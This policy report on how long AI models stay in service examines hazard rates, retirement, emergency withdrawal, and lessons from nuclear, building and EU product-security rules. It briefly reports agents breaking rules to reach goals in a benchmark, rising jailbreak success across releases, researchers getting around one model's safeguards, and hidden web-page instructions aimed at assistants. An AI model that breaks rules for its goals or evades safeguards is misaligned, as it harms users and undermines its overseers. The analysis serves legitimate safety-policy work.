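| Released copies of the weights | Keep working | Delisting and law enforcement |

The harm a model's outputs can do after it is retired is easy to overlook. If a model wrote insecure code for a hospital's website, the code stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report on what AI companies should do when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous, gives a worse example, in which a user has already circulated a design for a pathogen. It is then too late to contain that incident, and restricting the model can only prevent another.

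Deleting a retired model's stored weights would remove any chance of theft or of a careless return to service, and O'Brien and colleagues include destruction among the possible responses to a dangerous model. Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights rules this out for the models it covers. But archived weights can be easier to protect than those of a model in service, because they need not sit on thousands of working computers. Keeping old weights also lets a provider return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. For most models, keeping the weights under strict security seems the better choice. The case for deletion is much stronger for a model with a proven ability to help cause a catastrophe.

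Retiring a model also cannot undo the risk people have already borne. At the invented rate of 0.1% a year, a version deployed for the planned ten years would carry a total risk of about 1.0%. If the provider retires it after four years, the retirement avoids about 0.6%, but the public has already borne the other 0.4%, even if nothing went wrong. Some harm may also occur after retirement if an attacker got the model's help beforehand.

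### Counting the successor's risk

Most users of a retired version switch to another model, so avoiding 0.6% is too optimistic. The net reduction in risk is

(old rate − new rate) × t − switching risk

where t is how much longer people would have used the old version. The switching risk is a one-off, covering anything that goes wrong because of the change itself. For example, a medical app might rely on instructions that the new model interprets differently. This simple multiplication works as long as the risks are small. A positive result means that replacement makes people safer.

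Suppose an old version has a hazard rate of 0.10% a year and would have stayed in service for two more years. Its successor has a rate of 0.04% a year, and the switch carries a risk of 0.02%. (All the rates in these examples are invented.) Switching lowers the total risk over those two years by (0.10 − 0.04) × 2 − 0.02 = 0.10 percentage points, which is half the risk people would have faced with the old version.

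If the successor's rate is instead 0.12%, perhaps because it is more capable and its safeguards are no better, the result is (0.10 − 0.12) × 2 − 0.02 = −0.06 percentage points, so the replacement adds risk.

Even a safer successor takes time to offset the risk added by the switch. In the example where replacement helps, the successor lowers risk by 0.06 percentage points a year, so it takes four months to offset the 0.02 points that switching adds. A provider that replaces its model every year for a decade makes nine switches. If every version has the same risk of 0.1% a year, the switches add about 0.18 percentage points to the 1.0% that the public would have faced anyway.

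The old rate should include only the risk that retirement can remove. Suppose the provider has published the old weights, and half of the 0.10% comes from people running their own copies. Retirement would then remove only 0.05% a year, and the net reduction in the helpful example would fall to (0.05 − 0.04) × 2 − 0.02, which is zero. The new rate should describe whatever people use instead, which may not be the successor the provider recommends.

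### Whether newer versions are safer

Nobody has measured these rates directly, but there is evidence about how models change. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a study by The Future Society, an AI policy organisation. The researchers read 143 changelogs, the public notes listing what companies have changed, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. They judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely through society. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

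The researchers sorted updates by the kind of change and did not test the models for harm, so the 61.1% does not mean that most updates made models more dangerous. They counted new features, greater capabilities and wider availability as possible sources of risk. Launching the Gemini app on iPhones, for instance, changes who can use a model without changing its weights. The figures are nearly two years old, and many of the updates did not replace one version with another. The figures are better evidence that companies change their products often, mostly for reasons other than safety.

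More recent studies have tested old and new versions of models on the same tasks, with mixed results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared successors with their predecessors in nine model families, using 40 scenarios that tested whether an AI agent would break rules to reach its goal. Misconduct became less common in five families and more common in four. The clearest increases were in Grok, by 22.8 percentage points, and GPT, by 14.9, and both were statistically significant.

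Claude and GPT models also became easier to attack in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tried to obtain harmful answers from eight model releases using text and images. The attacks' overall success rate rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, although Claude remained the safest model family. GPT became slightly harder to attack with text alone but much easier with prompts that included images.

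The same two families look much better in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), where their rates of safety violations fell consistently with later release dates, while Gemini and Qwen improved less or unevenly. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test of AI agents, also found a large gain between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a smaller one between two DeepSeek versions. These results do not really contradict each other, because a developer can make a model better at refusing dangerous commands to a robot and, in the same version, worse at refusing harmful requests that come with a picture.

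Customers who upgrade to every new version may also meet problems that are missed by comparing only the first and newest versions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the gap between writing code that works and writing code that is also secure. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in a version between them. This pattern appeared only when the researchers gave each model 50 attempts at a task rather than one, so it may matter little to someone who accepts the first answer. Still, customers who moved to the middle version didn't benefit from the later improvement until they upgraded again.

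None of these tests gives a hazard rate. A successor can refuse dangerous requests more often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because the few answers that get through are much more useful to an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra was able to break into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol never could, so one failure of its safeguards could do far more harm. An assessor therefore has to estimate the successor's hazard rate separately for each harm, and cannot assume that it is lower because the model is newer.

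### Emergency withdrawal

Routine retirement, with its months of notice, is a poor model for handling a version that turns out to be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to plan for such cases before release, with agreed triggers, staff authorized to act and backup systems for essential customers.

They also point out that a company has many options short of switching a model off. It can:

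- block particular users, or admit only approved ones
- limit the number of prompts, users or applications
- restrict what the model can do, by filtering its outputs, disabling fine-tuning or shortening the text it can handle at once
- forbid high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing
- shut the model down, with or without destroying the weights

For example, if someone used a model to design a new pathogen, the company could keep it running only for safety-critical customers. Everyone else would use an older model until the company fixed the problem. If the older model might have the same fault, the company may have to withdraw it too.

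The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 came close to such an emergency. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The order required blocking only foreign nationals, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

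The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. If it is right, the suspension did little to reduce the risk from that technique. After the government gave its approval on 26 June, the company restored Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the earlier safeguards did. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, handles the requests that the filter blocks.

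The partial measures came later than the complete one because a company can restrict a model selectively only after it has built the means to do so. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in the same period, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If a company chooses its users at launch, it doesn't have to sort them in a hurry later.

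Withdrawal also becomes harder the longer a version has been in use. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products had come to depend on them. Shutting down a model that customers have built into their software can break that software, which in some industries could lead to deaths. The company may lose money and reputation, breach its contracts and lose customers to a less careful competitor. It may also doubt that withdrawal will achieve much if an open-weight model will soon be able to do the same things.

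These pressures are a reason to set stricter safety requirements for a version that will stay in service for a long time, even if its hazard rate never changes. Its provider could test the backup systems regularly and reserve the right in its contracts to restrict the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable.

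### Short lives and well-understood versions

The case for short deployments is strongest when a model has a known fault that its successor lacks. It is also strong when attackers are getting better at exploiting old models and the provider is not updating the safeguards around them. In both situations, the old model is likely to cause harm at a higher rate than the new one.

The argument is weaker when the main worry is a danger that nobody has found. In the earlier example, a version with a 1% chance of a hidden ability that causes the harm at a rate of 10% a year had a total risk of about 0.63% over ten years. Suppose the provider instead uses ten versions for a year each, and each has its own independent 1% chance of having such an ability. The risk is then about 0.095% each year, or about 0.95% over the decade. The total is about 50% higher with the shorter deployments because every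 new version is another chance to release something dangerous.

That result depends on the successors being no safer than the original. If better testing cut the chance of a hidden danger in every version from 1% to 0.5%, the total for the ten would be about 0.48%, below the single version's 0.63%. If all ten versions shared the same hidden ability or all lacked it, perhaps because the developer trained them in similar ways, the total would also be 0.63%.

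An old version also has a record, but the record's usefulness depends on the type of harm. If incidents occur at a constant rate, a period of length n without any rules out rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This follows from the lifetime formula, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. Ten million user-years without a certain kind of harm therefore suggest a rate below 0.3 cases per million user-years, provided someone would have noticed a case. That is useful evidence about a common problem such as bad medical advice.

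For a rare catastrophe, where calendar time matters more than the number of users, a clean deployment record provides almost no evidence of safety. By this standard, three years without a catastrophe cannot rule out a rate of one a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without one. Confidence that a model won't cause such a harm has to come from tests and from knowing what the model cannot do. An old version may well be safer in this respect, but mainly because it is less capable.

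Knowing a model's flaws helps only if somebody acts on that knowledge. OpenAI, for example, restored GPT-4o despite a weakness it had already acknowledged. A hospital that has used one version for two years may know which questions that version gets wrong and have a nurse check those answers. Switching early could replace known errors that the hospital guards against well with unknown ones.

So it makes sense to judge a replacement by how well it does customers' tasks and how much harm it could cause. Before setting a retirement date, a provider could run the successor on the old version's safety tests and on the tasks its most dependent customers care about. It could then move low-risk users first and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, which leaves some time for this, though a hospital may need longer to check a new model than a person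 who uses it to write emails.

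## Service life in rules for reactors, buildings, nuclear waste and connected products

Engineers and regulators in other fields have long had to decide whether something that will stay in use longer should have to be safer. Safety rules for nuclear reactors, buildings, buried nuclear waste and internet-connected products all take time into account, but in different ways.

### The yearly goal for reactors

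The most serious reactor accidents involve core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and can melt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for no more than one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. This goal serves a broader one, described in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces.

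The goal is the same whether a company plans to run a reactor for 20 years or 80. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the lifetime formula gives a 0.40% chance of core damage over 40 years and 0.80% over 80. If the NRC limited the lifetime risk to 0.40% instead, a reactor planned for 80 years would have to meet a yearly rate of 1 in 20,000.

The goal also applies to each reactor separately, so the public's total risk grows with the number of reactors. A hundred independent reactors that only just met the goal would have about a 33% chance of at least one core damage accident in 40 years, and about a 55% chance in 80. The actual chance could be much lower, since a reactor can do much better than the goal. Still, a limit on each reactor does not limit the total risk, and neither would a limit on each model version.

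British regulators also use a yearly rate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. US aviation regulators measure risk by hours of flight instead of years. They want any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

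The NRC does consider duration when a reactor's risk rises for a short time. For example, core damage is more likely while a safety pump is out for repair, so the NRC limits how long an operator may leave such equipment out of service. Its 2018 guide refers operators to separate guidance on using risk estimates to change these limits. As an invented example, suppose a repair raises the risk of core damage to ten times the rate that the yearly goal allows. Three days of this would add about 7% of a year's permitted risk, and a month would add about 74%. Similarly, when a fault is discovered in a hosted model, it may be reasonable to keep the model running for three days while its provider prepares a fix, at a level of risk that would be unacceptable for a year.

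### Licence renewal

The Atomic Energy Act limits the operating licences of most US nuclear plants to 40 years, after which the owner needs a renewal. Each renewal can add up to 20 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not limit the number of renewals.

The NRC began preparing for this in 1982 with a workshop on ageing plants, and then set up a research programme. A technical review group concluded that operators could readily manage many kinds of ageing, according to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Regulations*. The agency published its first renewal rule in 1991. When it revised the rule, the NRC (1995) decided to focus the renewal process on managing the effects of ageing.

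The current US rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Renewal of Operating Licenses for Nuclear Power Plants* (1995). A renewed licence carries over the plant's existing safety requirements, so the owner does not have to meet a lower yearly limit on risk in exchange for running the plant longer. The owner does have to show that ageing won't stop the plant from meeting those requirements.

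A reactor's owner lists the long-lived parts that do their job without moving, such as the reactor vessel, pipes, cables and the containment building, and explains how it will manage their ageing. Motors, batteries and the moving parts of pumps are exempt, presumably because ordinary testing reveals their faults. Parts that the operator already replaces on a schedule are also exempt.

The owner also has to find every safety calculation that assumed a fixed operating period. For instance, an engineer may have calculated that a pipe could survive 40 years of heating and cooling. For each such calculation, the owner must show that the result still holds for the added years, extend the calculation to the end of the new period, or commit to managing the effects of ageing on the part. If the review reveals a problem that already affects the current licence, the owner has to fix it now rather than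 at renewal.

This second task would transfer well to AI models. Suppose a developer approved a hosted model for one year on two grounds: no freely available software could keep the model working on a hacking task for more than an hour, and its filters blocked every known way around its refusals. Both claims were true at the time but could become false without any change to the weights. If the developer had listed them at release, it would know what to check before extending the model's service. It could show that a claim still held, forecast whether it would hold for another year, or add protection such as a new filter. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, such a list would have given it specific claims to review, even in a day.

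License renewal for reactors is a limited precedent for AI models. A reactor's materials crack and corrode, so inspectors mostly look at the plant itself. A review of an unchanged model would have to look mainly at its surroundings, which change faster than a reactor's materials do. Renewal also works only because an owner who fails the review must shut the reactor down, whereas nobody could be ordered to shut down an open-weight model.

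### Design lives and temporary structures

The common European standard for designing buildings and bridges, *EN 1990* (2002), requires engineers to choose a design working life. The European Commission's *Major Concepts of the EN Eurocodes* defines this as the period a structure is meant to be used with normal maintenance but no major repair. The standard suggests 10 years for temporary structures, 50 for ordinary buildings and 100 for bridges and monumental buildings.

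It expresses the required safety as a reliability index, written β, which is higher for safer structures. The index corresponds to a probability of failure:

P = Φ(−β)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a typical house or office, the target is 4.7 over one year and 3.8 over 50 years. The 50-year figure looks weaker, but it is nearly the same requirement stated for a longer period. An index of 4.7 means a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million. As in the lifetime formula, the yearly chances of survival multiply, so over n independent years

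Φ(βₙ) = [Φ(β₁)]ⁿ

After 50 years the total probability of failure is about 65 in a million, which corresponds to an index of 3.83, or 3.8 after rounding.

This conversion assumes that the main uncertainty is about loads that vary independently from year to year, such as wind. It does not hold for a hidden weakness in the concrete, which is either there from the start or not, like a hidden dangerous ability in a model.

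Temporary structures require a choice between the two ways of stating the target. If a pavilion that will stand for ten years meets the one-year target, it has about a 13 in a million chance of failing during its life. Its designer could instead argue that it should be allowed the same lifetime chance of failure as an office building, 65 in a million, over its ten years.

| Structure | Failure probability per year | Failure probability over its life |
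|---|---|---|
| Office building, 50 years | 1.3 in a million | 65 in a million |
| Pavilion held to the yearly target, 10 years | 1.3 in a million | 13 in a million |
| Pavilion given the office's lifetime allowance, 10 years | 6.5 in a million | 65 in a million |

A person in the third structure is five times as likely to be there when it collapses as a person who spends the same time in the office. *EN 1990* has no separate reliability target for temporary structures and does not list planned life among the factors for choosing a target. The targets in its tables depend mainly on how bad a collapse would be. The one-year reliability index rises from 4.2 for farm buildings that people rarely enter to 5.2 for grandstands and concert halls, so the permitted failure probability is more than a hundred times lower for the grandstands and concert halls.

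A shorter life can still make a structure cheaper to build. Fatigue and corrosion add up over the years, so a bridge meant to last 100 years needs more protection against them than a ten-year pavilion. A shorter life also lowers the chance of meeting extreme weather. Engineers normally use wind and snow loads that have a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, which means an 18% chance of being exceeded at least once in ten years and a 64% chance in 50. Safety factors provide a margin beyond these loads. The standard lets designers use a different probability where that is more appropriate. A tent that stands for one summer, for example, would not need to be designed for the full snow load.

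Two smaller provisions are also relevant to AI models. The first, a footnote, excludes structures from the temporary category if their owners can dismantle them and plan to use them again. Without it, the owner of a touring stage could count each weekend's use as a separate, very short service life. A developer could similarly make a model's deployment look short by retiring it from one product after a year while still serving the same weights in another.

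The other provision sets the target index for metal fatigue over 50 years between 1.5 and 3.8, depending on how easily engineers can inspect and repair the part and how much damage it can tolerate. An index of 1.5 means a failure probability of nearly 7%, about 900 times the probability at 3.8. Engineers can accept a much higher chance that a part will crack if someone will find the crack in time. By the same reasoning, a provider that monitors a hosted model and can correct it might release it with less certainty that it is safe than the developer of an open-weight model would need, however long either model stays in use.

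### Waste that nobody can tend

Some reactor waste will stay dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. The United States chose to bury this waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the repository has never opened. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual-Protection Standard*, the Department of Energy must show that a highly exposed person living nearby could expect to receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the site for the first 10,000 years. The limit then rises to 100 millirem a year until a million years have passed. By one widely used estimate, the average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

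The department has to look so far ahead because it cannot rely on anyone to manage the waste. A reactor has operators who can shut it down and a regulator who can order repairs. Nobody can promise that the Department of Energy will exist in 5,000 years, so the rock and the containers have to hold the waste without human help. The safety case has to be complete before burial, much as a developer's checks on open weights have to be complete before release.

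A short horizon could also miss the worst period. The Environmental Protection Agency's original standard, from 2001, ended after 10,000 years. A federal appeals court struck down that cut-off in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had recommended judging the site at the time of highest risk, whenever that came within the million years or so for which its geology should remain stable. The EPA points out that the court did not rule that the radiation limit itself was too weak.

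The EPA then had to choose a limit for the remaining 990,000 years. It first proposed 350 millirem a year. Most commenters opposed this, arguing that it was far higher than any earlier standard and unfair to future generations. The agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) lowered the limit to 100 millirem, which is still nearly seven times the limit for the first 10,000 years.

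The agency allowed more mainly because long-range predictions are uncertain. Calculations can illustrate how the site might behave in 300,000 years, but they cannot reliably detect the small differences in risk that regulators usually care about. The agency compared them to long-range weather forecasts, which are not expected to be as accurate as a forecast for tomorrow. Other countries had reached similar conclusions. France applied a firm dose limit for 10,000 years and then used the same number only as a reference value. Sweden required calculations to meet a numerical standard only for the first 1,000 years.

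Uncertainty is an odd reason to relax a safety limit, since it could equally justify a stricter one. The EPA's answer is fairly convincing because it chose 100 millirem a year, which international bodies already recommend as the limit for a member of the public's exposure to artificial sources, excluding medical treatment. People in the distant future would therefore get a level of protection that regulators accept for people today. Critics objected that this limit is meant to cover all such sources together and that the agency had allotted all of it to one site. The agency replied that other sources near Yucca Mountain were negligible.

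AI has no equivalent of the 100 millirem limit because international bodies have not agreed on a tolerable level of catastrophic risk from AI. If a regulator relaxed a limit for an open-weight model's later years because those years were hard to predict, there would be no agreed maximum to keep it from relaxing the limit too far.

Both limits at Yucca Mountain are yearly. Someone living there in the year 500,000 gets the same protection as someone in the year 20,000, and there is no cap on the total harm over a million years. In effect, the department has to show that the worst year is acceptable. A developer of open weights could similarly be required to show that the model's hazard rate would stay below a limit in every future year up to some horizon. A yearly test avoids the problem that any constant rate eventually produces a lifetime risk close to 100%. But the developer would still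 have to forecast the rate, and the test would not cap the total risk.

The time horizon for nuclear waste comes from the limits of forecasting. The Code of Federal Regulations defines the period of geologic stability as the time for which experts can project the site's geology within a reasonable range, and ends it at a million years, though the waste does not become harmless then. Judging by Stable Diffusion 1.5, forecasts for open-weight models may be reliable for only a few years.

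Human behaviour is harder to predict than geology. The National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for predicting it thousands of years ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*. The EPA therefore did not estimate how likely someone was to dig up the waste. Instead, it specified a simple scenario in which someone drills into the repository, and required the Department of Energy to show that the resulting doses would stay within limits. OpenAI similarly assumed an attack when it tested gpt-oss, and measured the result. But people remove the safeguards from open models on purpose, whereas drilling into buried waste would probably be a rare accident.

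### Support periods for connected products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. It addresses the risk that a product secure at purchase will become insecure later because attackers find a flaw the manufacturer never fixes.

Manufacturers must therefore deal with security flaws throughout a support period. The European Union set the minimum at five years, but if people are likely to use a product for less time, its support period is the expected time of use. Manufacturers must consider what users can reasonably expect and what the product is for, according to *Support period*, an online guide to the act. They must also show buyers the date support will end. The European Commission can set a higher minimum for a type of product if its support periods prove too short.

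The act ties support to how long people are expected to use the product, so a manufacturer cannot limit support for a washing machine to two years simply by announcing that support will end then. A similar principle would make it harder for an AI developer to claim a short lifetime for a model that customers were clearly going to build products on.

A longer product life adds years of work for the manufacturer but does not raise the security standard at launch. The added years give the company a financial reason to make the product secure from the start, since it may later have to fix every flaw it leaves in. A company that fails to supply security updates may also be liable for any resulting damage under a separate EU directive, even if it was not at fault.

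A software maker that has released a substantially changed version may limit its security updates to the newest one, provided that users of the old version can switch free of charge and without paying to change their equipment. This would suit a provider that replaces its models every year. But customers who have to test the new model before relying on it might reasonably object that switching isn't free.

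Under the act, users can turn off automatic updates, and they can keep using a product after its support ends. If the product has a screen or something similar, the manufacturer should use it to tell them that support has ended.

The act entered into force in December 2024, as CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance to support implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act* notes, but applies in stages. The law firm DLA Piper gives the following dates:

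- 11 June 2026 for the rules on the bodies that check products
- 11 September 2026 for manufacturers' duty to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting
- 11 December 2027 for most of the rest, including support periods

The EU's legal database marks the act as changed since its adoption, although the current consolidated text still has the original publication date of 20 November 2024. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission adopted guidance on how to apply the act. The guidance is not legally binding, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

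### How far the act covers AI models

Whether a hosted model falls within the act depends on how people access it. The act covers a manufacturer's remote computing when a product needs it to perform one of its functions. One of the act's examples is a mobile app that depends on a service developed by the app's maker. By that reasoning, a chatbot company's phone app would be a covered product, and the servers that generate its answers would probably be covered too.

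The act treats the same model differently when a business sends it requests through an API. It leaves software that customers use purely as an online service to another EU law, on the security of networks and important services. If a company builds an app on another company's model, the model does not count as part of the app, because it is a cloud service developed outside the app company's responsibility. The act could therefore cover the same weights when people use them through one app but not through another. This is an interpretation of the act's opening explanations, and a court or regulator might read them differently.

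Physical and installed products that contain AI are simpler cases under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A toy with a built-in chatbot has to meet the act's requirements like any other connected toy. Some products also count as high-risk under the AI Act, a separate EU law. If such a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, regulators will treat it as meeting the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. Its manufacturer has to consider attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data.

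Most freely downloadable models are probably outside the act. It applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which excludes open-source software that its maker does not earn money from. Hosting files on a public site does not make the host a supplier either. The volunteers who keep Stable Diffusion 1.5 online would therefore have no duty to support it for five years, and storing their copy would not give the hosting site that duty.

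A company that publishes weights while selling related services is a harder case, because the act treats some indirect ways of earning money as commercial. It is also unclear whether open weights count as open-source software. The act's definition requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. Developers often publish weights without the training code, however, and some licences forbid certain uses. A model that didn't meet the definition would lose the special treatment for open-source software, but it would still come under the act only if someone supplied it commercially.

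Even when the act clearly covers a model, it addresses attackers who exploit a flaw in the product, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI assistant reads, but not owners who use a secure model to write malware or make sexual images of a neighbour. For open weights, a support period would require the developer to warn users about known flaws and publish corrected versions, but anyone who wants a dangerous model would ignore both.

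### Failure rates, inspections and attackers

None of these four regimes has a stricter yearly limit for things that will be in use for longer. Time enters in other ways.

| Regime | What the rule limits | What more time brings |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Chance of core damage per reactor-year | A review of ageing before each extension |
| European buildings | Chance of failure over a stated period | More allowance for fatigue and corrosion |
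| Yucca Mountain | Highest yearly dose to a person nearby | A looser limit after 10,000 years |
| Connected products in the EU | Security flaws left unfixed | A longer duty to supply updates |

This is some evidence against tightening a model's yearly limit simply because the model will stay available. But reactor and building regulators can use a constant yearly limit partly because they know a good deal about how reactors and buildings fail and can inspect them as they age.

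That knowledge is less certain than it looks, because nobody has established the rate of core damage by counting accidents. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the accident at Fukushima Daiichi alone interrupts any recent accident-free period. Engineers instead use models that combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which break often enough to count, into an estimate for the whole plant. The NRC has a database of cases in which several parts failed for a common reason. *Some Frequently Asked Questions* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC research report, discusses why the agency still needs such models when it has real accidents to learn from. The agency also allows only small increases in risk, because of the uncertainties and because new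 safety issues keep appearing even in a mature industry.

Structural engineers are equally cautious about their figures. The failure probabilities in *EN 1990* are "notional" values for comparing designs, and they exclude human error, which causes many real failures. Most of the standard's safety factors come from long experience of which buildings stay up.

AI developers, by contrast, cannot calculate the chance of a catastrophe from the failure rates of a model's parts, because nobody knows what the relevant parts are or how their failures combine. Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" in 2024. They advised companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose which abilities should trigger extra safety measures, and then rely mainly on tests for those abilities. Nobody can estimate AI risk precisely enough to apply a rule that allows 0.1%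 a year for one model and 0.01% for another.

Models are also harder to inspect. An engineer can measure a crack in a pipe and compare it with last year's measurement. Testers can question a model for months, but failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Testing models is easier in one respect, because every copy of the weights is identical and a test on one copy applies to all of them, while each bridge needs its own inspection. But a newly discovered weakness is also present in every copy at once.

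The deeper difference is that attackers look for the weakest point in a design, while the wear on steel is not deliberate. The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the four regimes built around intelligent opponents, and it contains no failure probability, such as an estimate of how often attacks on a baby monitor would succeed in its fourth year. It requires the manufacturer to keep fixing flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product. For misuse of AI models, which also depends on what attackers learn, a similar duty may be easier to enforce than a numerical limit, but it can work only while somebody can still get the fix to the model.

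## Safety cases that hold for a fixed period

Before each licence renewal, a reactor's owner must show that the plant can run safely for a further stated period. Some proposals for AI take a similar approach using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They later spread to fields such as healthcare and carmaking.

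### Choosing the length of the window

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues made the proposal closest to a lifetime rule. As an example, they limit the chance of a catastrophe in each deployment window to 0.1%. Whoever writes the safety case chooses the window's length, and that choice can matter more than the limit.

The figures in the table apply to a model that only just meets the 0.1% threshold in every window, and whose developer renews the safety case each time it runs out.

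| Length of each window | Permitted risk per year | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2% | 11% |
| 6 months | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If the same risk limit applies to each review period, whatever its length, frequent reviews can allow more total risk even though they seem more careful. Over ten years, a developer who only just passes every monthly review is allowed more than a hundred times as much risk as one who only just passes a single ten-year review. The requirement is stricter for longer review periods but not for longer deployments, because each one-year period has the same limit however many times the developer renews. A developer can therefore avoid the stricter requirement by asking for a shorter period.

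Stating the threshold as a rate would close this loophole. At 0.1% a year, the limit for a one-month window would be about 0.008%. The only advantage of a short window would then be fresher evidence. Clymer and colleagues do want the threshold to depend on how bad the outcome would be. They would set a much lower limit on the chance of humanity losing control of its future than on the chance of an accident that kills a few dozen people.

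Their threshold applies to everything the developer submits for approval together, which can include many models and the people and software that keep them safe. For example, a submission could cover OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4 and the contractors who review suspicious outputs. This partly answers the objection that a rule applied to each version would pass ten short-lived versions and fail one long-lived one. If a company wrote one safety case for all its models, replacing a version halfway through the window would not reset the count. The problem would remain if the company wrote a separate safety case for each version.

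Clymer and colleagues want independent auditors to keep checking whether the safety case still holds, and regulators to revoke approval before it expires if new evidence undermines the case. For instance, users may find new ways around the safeguards, or a system that learns during use may pick up dangerous knowledge.

### A forecast for the next month

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed example. It describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

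The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, checks users' identities, filters the assistant's inputs and outputs, and bans people who keep making suspicious requests. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards, and fixes the reported jailbreaks daily.

To find out how well this works, the company hires testers to extract answers to a set of harmful requests written by experts, and records how long they take. Banning testers who behave suspiciously would interrupt the test, so the company instead adds time to their record to represent the effort of getting a new account.

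The company then estimates the expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts each year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance that someone who works on an attempt for time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long would-be attackers are willing to work. The integral is therefore the average chance that an attempt succeeds.

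Safeguards lower the risk by slowing attacks. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and can use five a day, which takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting around the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 80 days, and many attackers will have given up by then.

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success would kill 1,000 people.

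| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 10 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.15% | 15 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 100 |

The protected assistant adds five expected deaths a year to the ten that would have happened anyway. The company compares these five deaths, the assistant's marginal risk, with its limit of, say, 20 a year.

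The company keeps testing after release, and its testers look for new jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as real attackers would. If the estimated risk is rising toward the limit, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict access to the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, but they tested whether it would be short enough in their example. They simulated a deployment in which someone finds a jailbreak that works on every question. The risk takes time to rise because a novice still needs weeks or months to carry out an attack. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a company that needs one month to react would have some time to spare.

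The company therefore has to show only that the risk will stay below the limit for about the next month, even if the safeguards fail, and that it will notice and respond in time. It doesn't have to predict what attackers will be able to do in five years. The model's total lifetime is not part of the calculation, so the same argument works on the first day and in the tenth year, provided the company keeps repeating it.

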